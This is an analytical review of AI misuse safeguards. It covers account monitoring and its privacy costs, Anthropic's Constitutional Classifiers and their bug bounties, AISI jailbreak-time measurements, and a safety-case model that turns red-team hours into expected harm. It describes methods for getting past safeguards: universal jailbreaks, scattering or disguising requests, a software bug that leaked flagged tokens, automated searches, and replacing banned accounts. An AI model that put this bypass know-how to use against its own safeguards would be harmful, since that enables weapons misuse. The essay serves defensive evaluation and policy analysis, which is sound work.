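They tested this with 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functionality. They counted a defence as usable only if it refused at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences they tested stopped the attacks within those limits. On types of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and all succeeded by the second. One idealised defence, given exact information about what every request would provide, could stop every attack, but only by refusing more than 22% of the harmless requests for the same functionality.

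Differences between the two tests help explain their results. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary programming and web-browsing sessions, few of which would have included the same requests as the attacks. Sun and colleagues deliberately included harmless users who asked for the same things as the attackers. They also set stricter limits on false alarms, and the cross-account monitor's 1.5% rate would have exceeded their limit for unrelated traffic. How well such monitoring works in practice depends partly on how many legitimate users ask similar questions, which neither test measured on a live service. The tasks in the second test were synthetic, and Sun and colleagues say that their results do not estimate how common such attacks are.

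Their suggested remedies mostly give companies more information about users or restrict what users can do. A company could link accounts through payment details or reputation, accept credentials that prove something about a user without revealing who they are, or limit powerful tools to approved users, but each of these measures would make access harder for some people.

Stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model, weaken identity checks further. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals steal customers' keys and use them for their own work. The misuse then appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. One politically motivated attacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A user-level defence might detect a sudden change in a customer's behaviour, but it could also block the victim of the theft.

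### Account monitoring and its privacy cost

Developers already look beyond single chats. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff who review them in context, including relevant behaviour over time. If OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Users can appeal a ban. When OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police.

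Human review is a sensible response to the base-rate problem, but it intrudes on users' privacy. In the million-user example, reviewers would read the chats of 111 harmless people for every malicious one. OpenAI says that reviewers have limited access to user information and must keep it confidential. It doesn't say how many of the accounts they review turn out to be harmless, so outsiders can't judge how much private conversation the reviews expose.

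Storing 30 requests is less intrusive than storing a full history, but they would be the 30 that a classifier rated most suspicious. For many harmless users, those would be questions about drugs, illness, sex or violence, which they may have asked a chatbot because they didn't want to ask a person. Monitoring across accounts is more intrusive still, since it compares each user's requests with everyone else's.

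Summarising chats before anyone reads them does not remove the privacy risk. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that a local copy of Clio, Anthropic's system for studying usage while protecting privacy, could leak details from synthetic medical chats. However, Anthropic reported that outside auditors could not identify any users.

Stricter identity checks would make it harder to open spare accounts, and Brown and colleagues mention bank rules on verifying customers as a possible model. But banks mostly hold financial records, whereas a chatbot company that verified names would have a record of what each customer had asked in private. People without identity documents might lose access, and dissidents or abuse victims might stop asking for help.

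When a product is built on another company's model, the model's developer may see all of the product's users as one customer. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for such businesses, recommends sending a stable identifier for each user with every request. The business can create it by hashing an email address, which turns the address into a code that doesn't directly reveal it. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the whole business, without receiving that person's name. Sending the identifier is optional, and the guide warns that blocks will be effective only if businesses stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

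The guide also says that OpenAI can hold back a reply for more checks when a user may be breaking the rules, so a harmless user has only a short wait. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it completely blocks the identifier from its models. It currently applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, where teachers and researchers have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous substances. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so one blocked by mistake could stay blocked permanently.

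## Public attempts to break Anthropic's safety classifiers

Account monitoring treats repeated attempts to break safeguards as a warning sign, but Anthropic has also paid outsiders to make such attempts. They attacked its Constitutional Classifiers, which block information useful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly every forbidden request in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that this is the kind of jailbreak most useful to a novice, who needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

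### From written rules to filters

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the research, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues turned such rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests in every category of the constitution, with harmful and harmless replies to them.
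2. Software translated and reworded these examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invented further attacks, some of them spread over several turns.
4. The researchers added a pool of harmless requests and trained smaller or similar-sized language models to tell the two kinds of content apart.

To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

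The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the chance that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software stops the reply. It can't undo that decision, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and a long harmless reply gives the classifier more chances to stop it by mistake.

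An attempt now succeeds only if the input classifier misses the request, the model answers it, and the output classifier misses the answer:

P(success) = P(input missed) × P(harmful reply, given that) × P(output missed, given both)

Sharma and colleagues measured the classifiers' effect on a sample of prompts from their testers. With safety training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 20 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success at the 14% rate, and about 600 at the 0.5% rate. Real prompts vary in how likely they are to succeed, so the chance of at least one success would rise more slowly than this calculation suggests.

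Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful reply to only 16% of these prompts, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much to get past the filters. A separate test used 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, including many of the most effective known attacks. According to Anthropic, 86% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and 4.4% worked with an improved version of the classifiers.

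### The bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic first ran a private bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who report security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to spend two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all of them. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons.

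| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Participants who got answers to every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Rewards | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The bounty's 183 "active" participants each sent at least 15 messages and had at least three blocked. The total time they spent is a rough estimate from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

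Testers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine contained more than six such answers. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six questions across several reports. Many high-scoring reports relied on very long replies or on harmless-sounding versions of the questions. Sharma and colleagues think these replies were less useful than their scores suggest.

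One report first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the replies, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the bug.

The prototype tested in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial chatbot, which makes the bounty result less impressive. The improved version, using rules about chemical weapons only, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a statistically insignificant increase of about 19 conversations. With these rules, it also required 23.7% more computation. With the broader rules used in the bounty, the improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic.

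The demonstration is therefore more relevant to a real product. In it, 13,960 people had more than 800,000 chats over an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The 339 in the table are those who passed at least one level, and they account for more than 300,000 of the chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another method was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions.

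The prototype was presumably harder to break, since it refused so many requests, but the counts in the two results are too small to show it. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random once every 3,700 hours on average, a test of 4,720 hours would still have a 28% chance of finding none.

Two features of the demonstration made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could keep working on the same target.

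The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues answer that a weapon takes many steps. In a calculation they call illustrative, they assume that an attacker as good as their best tester would get a detailed answer for 60% of the steps and partial information for the rest. If partial information were useless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6^10, or 0.6%. But an attacker may need the chatbot for only two or three steps and find the rest in a textbook, in which case a partial jailbreak could be enough.

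### Reading the reply together with the question

The first classifiers checked each side of the exchange separately, so testers could get past them by scattering a request through harmless material or by getting a reply that looked innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it.

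Disguising a conversation also makes the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, one such disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. The difference suggests that an attacker who keeps looking might find a disguise that barely reduces accuracy.

Context should also help with long conversations, though not with tasks split across separate chats.

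The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. The researchers then added a cheap first stage that reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the activations that the chatbot computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing. In training, they averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from stopping a harmless reply. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system then combines the two scores:

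final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers, whose scores on jailbreak attempts are more closely correlated.

In another bounty, testers attacked each version using eight questions. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that produced answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on more than five of the eight questions.

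| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Relative cost | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Its lower vulnerability rate could easily be luck, though, because at the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is better, since the three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. Even that comparison is rough, because the questions and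 the payment rules changed between some of the tests.

The clearest gain is that the final system needs less extra computation. If the old pair of classifiers added about a quarter to the computation required, as the improved version did in 2025, the final system adds less than 1%.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported a year earlier. But they also report a rate of 0.073% for the older design on live traffic, so most of the drop must have come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, training data or rules.

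A rate of 0.05% is one message in 2,000. Blocks are not spread evenly across users, but if they were, someone who sends 1,000 messages a year would have a 39% chance of at least one. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. A chemistry student could therefore be blocked much more often than the average user.

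Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, reduces the effect of a block by sending the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" triggered the switch. People who work in biology therefore get the weaker model for some of their ordinary work.

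### Effort as a measure of strength

Developers and testers often measure a safeguard by how long it takes to find the first universal jailbreak. This time is easier to interpret than a success rate on a fixed list of attacks, because people adapt to the defence they face. Attempts to estimate risk from hours of jailbreaking effort also start with this measure.

The time needed to break the classifiers can be measured in one person's hours, all participants' combined hours, or calendar time. In the test of the final system, the person who found the one high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, while all the testers together spent 1,736. A skilled and lucky attacker would need closer to 30 hours, and an average participant closer to 1,736. In the public demonstration, the first universal jailbreak took less than a week because hundreds of people were working at once.

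A test that finds no universal jailbreak gives only a lower bound on the effort needed to find one. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one per 580 hours. The testers' skill matters at least as much as the hours they spend. For the earlier two-stage system, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Experts outside the bounty did find some, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

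Incentives also affect the result. Sharma and colleagues paid for any answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so testers had little reason to look for a better method after that. In the public demonstration, Anthropic announced cash prizes two days in, and the first complete successes came later that week. The prizes may have attracted better attackers or kept people trying, though several days of practice could also explain the timing. Rewards of fifteen or twenty thousand dollars are small compared with what a government or a large criminal group could spend.

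Counting only hours of human work also leaves out work done by computers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of one GPU running for 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone who has such a tool may need far less expertise than its inventors did.

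The largest omission is what happens after someone shares a method. A jailbreak that took 30 hours to find and then reached 1,000 people would have cost less than two minutes of searching per person. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity treats this as a separate question. It grades a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of harmful task it works on
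- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the method

A public method gets the highest score on the last of these. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore make it more serious overnight, without any change to the model. A jailbreak can also become less serious, and Anthropic gives the example of one that helps a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. That jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

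### Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's own specialists have tested more systems than any of the company bounties covered. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that the answers obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The table adds two other measurements, from a talk called *State of Jailbreaks* and from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5.

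| System | Kind of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another unnamed model, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, tested on two kinds of request | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

AISI's estimate that expert effort rose about fortyfold comes from the first two rows. In the first test, though, the expert found and used a method that was already public, whereas the second test required a new one. The estimate therefore compares the effort of copying a jailbreak with that of inventing one. If someone published the second method and the developer did nothing, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

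Some safeguards have improved, since the public methods no longer worked on the second model. AISI attributes this to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. But it also found that some recent models could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that the same model could have strong safeguards for biology and weak ones for nearly everything else. The five-hour figure is accurate, but it covers only a narrow category.

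More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. Even that work gives little protection to models whose weights anyone can download, because users can easily remove the refusals and switch off the classifiers.

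These times are for experts, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. But experts increasingly automate the repetition. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a model that refused a dangerous request until AISI's team sent it thousands of automated prompts. The article also mentions a test of OpenAI's newest chatbot that took about six hours, apparently the one in the last row of the table.

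AISI argues for safeguards on the grounds that they delay misuse, not that they can prevent all of it. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so one without safeguards will eventually exist, but strong defences on the leading models give society some time to prepare. On that view, a safeguard that takes seven hours to break can be worth having, as long as somebody notices the break and repairs it.

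### Turning jailbreaks into repairs

A bounty gives people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them to the developer. OpenAI describes the next steps as reproducing the jailbreak, fixing it and testing again. When a later bounty on the classifiers ended in May 2025, Anthropic opened another for Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company would also accept reports of universal jailbreaks seen on social media or public forums, if those jailbreaks drew out information related to biological threats. Public jailbreaks most need a quick fix because anyone can copy them.

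Criminals won't report a jailbreak they find, but searching for one leaves evidence. Testers of the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system averaged about 114 attempts an hour. At that rate, someone searching for 30 hours would make about 3,400 attempts, and the classifiers would presumably flag many of them. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. Spreading the attempts across several accounts would make the pattern harder to see, as with split tasks.

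Repairing safeguards can involve serious disruption, as it did in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

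Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also made the system flag more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after users had been without it for nearly three weeks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and said it had given attackers nothing new, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

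Even at a 99% block rate, repeated attempts might get something through. Anthropic says the information in such cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is correct, it matters more than the block rate. Government testers who tried the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

GPT-5.5 is a less reassuring case. The jailbreak that AISI developed in six hours worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn tasks with tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify that the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other outside tests. That is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether AISI could have broken the final safeguards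 again.

The same system card reports a better result for biology, where persistent experts got the model itself to fail but a separate classifier caught the serious jailbreaks. Constitutional Classifiers use the same idea, that a second system can stop a reply after the first has made a mistake.

Outsiders sometimes overstate what they have found. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the published outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Its wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic could find only the misuse it recognised. At the end of June, it also said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for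 Fable 5.

That claim can be true despite many narrower failures. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the strongest automated search broke Opus 4.8 on more than a tenth of the harmful requests. The requests covered ten categories of harm, and a classifier trained on rules about weapons is not designed to block most other kinds of harmful reply. For those, the only barrier may be the model's own tendency to refuse, which repeated attempts can overcome much faster.

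## A safety case that prices the attacker's time

Testers can measure how many hours it takes to break a safeguard, but a developer still has to decide how many hours are enough. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AISI, propose a way to turn those hours into an estimate of harm. The developer in their example is hypothetical, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several possible routes.

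A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The writer starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Here the broad claim is that an AI assistant's expected harm stays below a threshold T with its safeguards in place. T could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year.

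Clymer and colleagues assume that without safeguards, the assistant could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm, so their argument depends on the safeguards working. They consider only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks.

### From hours to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a real attacker would need. A red team of contractors and bounty participants then tries to get answers from the guarded model. Testers can reword or divide the requests and start with the easiest. Each answer gets a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer).

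For each tester, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting around the safeguards. If a tester gets no requests fulfilled for 30 hours and then nearly all of them in the next two, the tester has probably found a universal jailbreak. A slow, steady climb suggests that each request needed separate work. Results from Anthropic's public demonstration fall between these patterns. According to the company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four participants who answered all eight questions needed about 50 hours on average, and the last question alone took at least three hours.

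An "uplift model" converts the combined curves into expected harm. (Brown and colleagues used "uplift" for extra correct answers, whereas here it means extra harm.) The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after t hours of work. The function f(t) describes how long attackers persist, so the integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The uplift is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

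Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and the chance of success without an assistant. They use tests of the model's abilities to estimate p(t) for the unguarded assistant. The red team's curves then show how much the safeguards delay an attacker. If an attacker makes Q requests per hour of ordinary work, r requests take r/Q hours. Getting around the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) hours, so

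p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success E(r) hours later. Clymer and colleagues use the curve for the unguarded assistant in their formula for harm with no assistant. This is presumably a misprint, since a guarded assistant could then never add any harm.

An invented example shows how the delay matters. Suppose a novice using an unguarded assistant has no chance of success in the first 100 hours, then gains two percentage points for every 100 hours after that. Half of attackers give up after 200 hours, 40% after 500 and 10% after 1,000. The table shows their chances of success.

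| Hours before giving up | Share of attackers | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Safeguards cost 100 hours | Safeguards cost 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 40% | 1% | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4% | 18% | 16% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.8% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.4% |

In the last column, someone with 500 hours would do better without the assistant, so the table uses the 1% chance of succeeding alone. With ten attempts a year, the unguarded assistant would add about 0.52 successful attacks per year. Safeguards that take up 100 hours of an attacker's time would reduce this to 0.32, though they would barely slow people who are prepared to spend 1,000 hours. Safeguards that take up 400 hours would reduce it to 0.06. If the developer's threshold were one extra attack per decade, only the 400-hour safeguards would be good enough.

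### Bans, identity checks and message limits

Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. In the main test, the developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them, lets them continue and adds time to their totals. A separate red team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban when the company checks customers' identities. Experts adjust that figure for methods the team can't legally try. The attacker's total is then

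hours searching + number of bans × hours per replacement account

Suppose a tester searches for 40 hours, is banned 12 times and would need 5 hours to replace each account. The total is 40 + 12 × 5, or 100 hours, most of it from the bans. If the model's help would save an attacker 80 hours, breaking the safeguards takes more time than it saves. If the help would save 300 hours, the attacker still saves 200 hours overall. Clymer and colleagues note that experts need the full uplift model only when this comparison doesn't give an obvious answer.

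Bans and identity checks delay an attacker much more together than separately. The 12 bans would add only two hours if replacing an account took ten minutes, but 240 hours if it took 20 hours. Even the strictest identity check adds no time if the company never bans the attacker, so the calculation also depends on how well the company detects suspicious users.

The example safety case has no limit on the number of messages, although such a limit would also slow an attacker. With a limit of 100 messages a day, the roughly 3,400 attempts that testers of Anthropic's newer classifiers would make in 30 hours would take 34 days. The attacker could work on other parts of the project for most of that time, so it shouldn't count as 34 days of effort. The attacker could also use ten accounts and finish in under four days. Opening the nine extra accounts would take 45 hours, at 5 hours each, so how much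 a message limit slows an attacker also depends on identity checks.

### After release

A safeguard that passes its tests can still fail later, because many more people can look for weaknesses once the model is public. The hypothetical developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps the red team working after release, for months if necessary. If the developer predicts from a test that risk will cross the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

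The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a company needs to react. To check whether it was short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. Because each attempt takes a long time, the risk rose gradually and crossed the threshold after three months, so a developer that reacted within one month would have acted well before then.

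This result comes from example settings, and it assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. A widely reported jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The margin also disappears if an attacker can cause the harm within days, a problem that Clymer and colleagues leave for future work. In its 2025 report, Anthropic similarly conceded that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little help.

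Later events give mixed evidence about reaction times. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a company can cut off access to a model almost immediately, though it did so under a government order. Repairs have been slower. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that jailbreaks found privately, through its bounty and outside testers, had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

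A company might also change the threshold instead of restricting the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects leading developers to modify or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A numerical threshold would at least make such a change easier to see.

### How long attackers persist

The weakest input is probably f(t), because nobody has good data on how long novices would keep trying to cause a catastrophe, and red teaming can't provide it. In the invented example, suppose 30% of attackers, rather than 10%, persisted for 1,000 hours, and only 20% stopped at 500. With safeguards that take up 400 hours of an attacker's time, the extra risk from the assistant would triple, from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points per attempt.

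Clymer and colleagues cite only expert assessment as evidence that the uplift model's assumptions and estimates are cautious enough. Surveys of people's judgement can be poor evidence. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that a survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. That survey concerned AI research, not misuse, but how long a would-be terrorist might persist seems at least as hard for experts to judge.

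Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and they warn that overly cautious estimates would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. I would trust such a model more for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a risk is below a precise threshold, because many of the same guesses affect both sides of a comparison.

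The chance of success without AI is also hard to estimate. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team reports for rarely measuring what motivated people could achieve with ordinary tools such as web search. The uplift model includes that baseline as an input, which someone still has to estimate. In one Anthropic trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, but every plan contained critical failures. Converting those scores into chances of success after 500 hours would require another guess.

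### Testers, attackers and shared methods

The argument also requires testers to be at least as able as attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that testers' skills and resources affect the results. Clymer and colleagues try to meet this requirement with rules for the red team. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Testers cannot own shares in the company, since they might then prefer not to delay a release.

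These rules should produce testers who are better than the average novice, as the safety case claims, but they don't guarantee testers better than the most talented person in a much larger pool of attackers. Many real attackers also aren't novices. WDBO reports that the misuse Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups. Such groups can spend far more than $30,000, so a developer would need a separate safety case for them.

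Novices can also use jailbreaks that other people have found. Clymer and colleagues account for this by letting testers search the internet and black markets, with enough money to buy whatever a novice could afford. If a jailbreak is for sale, the results therefore show a sharp fall in the hours required. The developer also offers a bounty, and buys jailbreaks itself if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

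In May 2025, Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak paid at most $26,000, or $520 an hour if a skilled tester took 50 hours. A novice with nearly $30,000 could have offered more. By February 2026, the maximum was $45,000, which no single novice in the safety case could match. A seller could still make more by selling the same method to two or three people. Anthropic considers a long-lasting secret market unlikely, because none of the buyers could report the method and collect the bounty.

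### When software does the searching

AI agents could undermine a measure based on human hours because an automated search needs almost no human attention. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, on the two most vulnerable models tested, random automated combinations of known techniques exposed the same weak areas as attacks designed by experts, though the experts succeeded more often.

Bans could still make an automated search take more of the attacker's time than a manual one. Suppose automation cuts the 40 hours of searching to 4 hours of human attention but makes ten times as many attempts, and bans rise in proportion. The attacker would then need 120 replacement accounts, which would take 600 hours at 5 hours each, so the automated search would take about six times as much of the attacker's time as the manual one. If agents could also cut the human attention needed to replace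 each account to ten minutes, the total would fall to 24 hours.

The difficulty of getting a new account may therefore become more important than the difficulty of finding a jailbreak. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, describes an AISI test in which an AI agent registered accounts on a real website and got past its sign-up check. That check was presumably much weaker than one requiring government ID, but the result still suggests that companies should test how easily agents, as well as people, can replace an account.

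Clymer and colleagues don't discuss automated probing as a separate problem, but their rules partly cover it. Testers may use any resource available to novices, including other AI models, so continued testing should detect when automation makes jailbreaks easier. For this to work, the developer would need to record human attention and computing costs separately. Otherwise, 30 hours of unattended computing would appear to deter attackers as much as 30 hours of human work.

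### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published a safety case that converts red-team hours into a numerical estimate of harm. Anthropic's 2025 report comes closest. In it, Anthropic lists the ways someone might get sustained help with a weapon, such as using a public jailbreak, buying a private one or stealing the model, and argues that its safeguards make each difficult or unlikely. But the company considered confident numerical statements about catastrophic risk infeasible at the time, and described its approach as "largely qualitative".

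The report contains one forecast that outsiders could partly check. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten. In February 2026, it said it knew of none since the classifiers' launch the previous May. But it gave its overall estimate in words, calling its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It also said it was uncertain about attackers' skills, which the uplift model would have to represent as a number.

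Neither report estimates how much time bans or message limits add to an attack. Identity checks appear mainly as a way to give people more access. Anthropic manually vets customers who need its models without the classifiers, including a life sciences company that can have up to 10,000 exemptions. For Fable 5, Anthropic plans to block some legitimate but risky security work until it is better able to limit access to only those people it knows are trustworthy. The company also had no reliable way to check users' nationality in June, so the identity checks in the example safety case may be stricter than those in a real product.

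Anthropic's February report also recommends that all developers whose models could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons present a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It calls for safeguards that are hard to circumvent "reliably, sustainably", but doesn't specify how many hours circumventing them should take. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, includes procedures for outside review of its risk reports, and reviewers could ask for those numbers.

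Some critics object to how AI developers use safety cases in general. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model, whereas in other industries the argument begins during design and continues until the system is retired. They warn that a safety case can otherwise become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also discuss Greenblatt's view that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that companies should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a safety case should involve collecting evidence throughout development.

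Clymer and colleagues' example avoids part of this criticism because testing continues after release. But it starts with a model that already has dangerous abilities, and discusses removing dangerous material from the training data only in an appendix. Feakins and colleagues' own sample argument covers training data, identity checks and the hours of red teaming needed to find a jailbreak, but leaves the number of hours blank.

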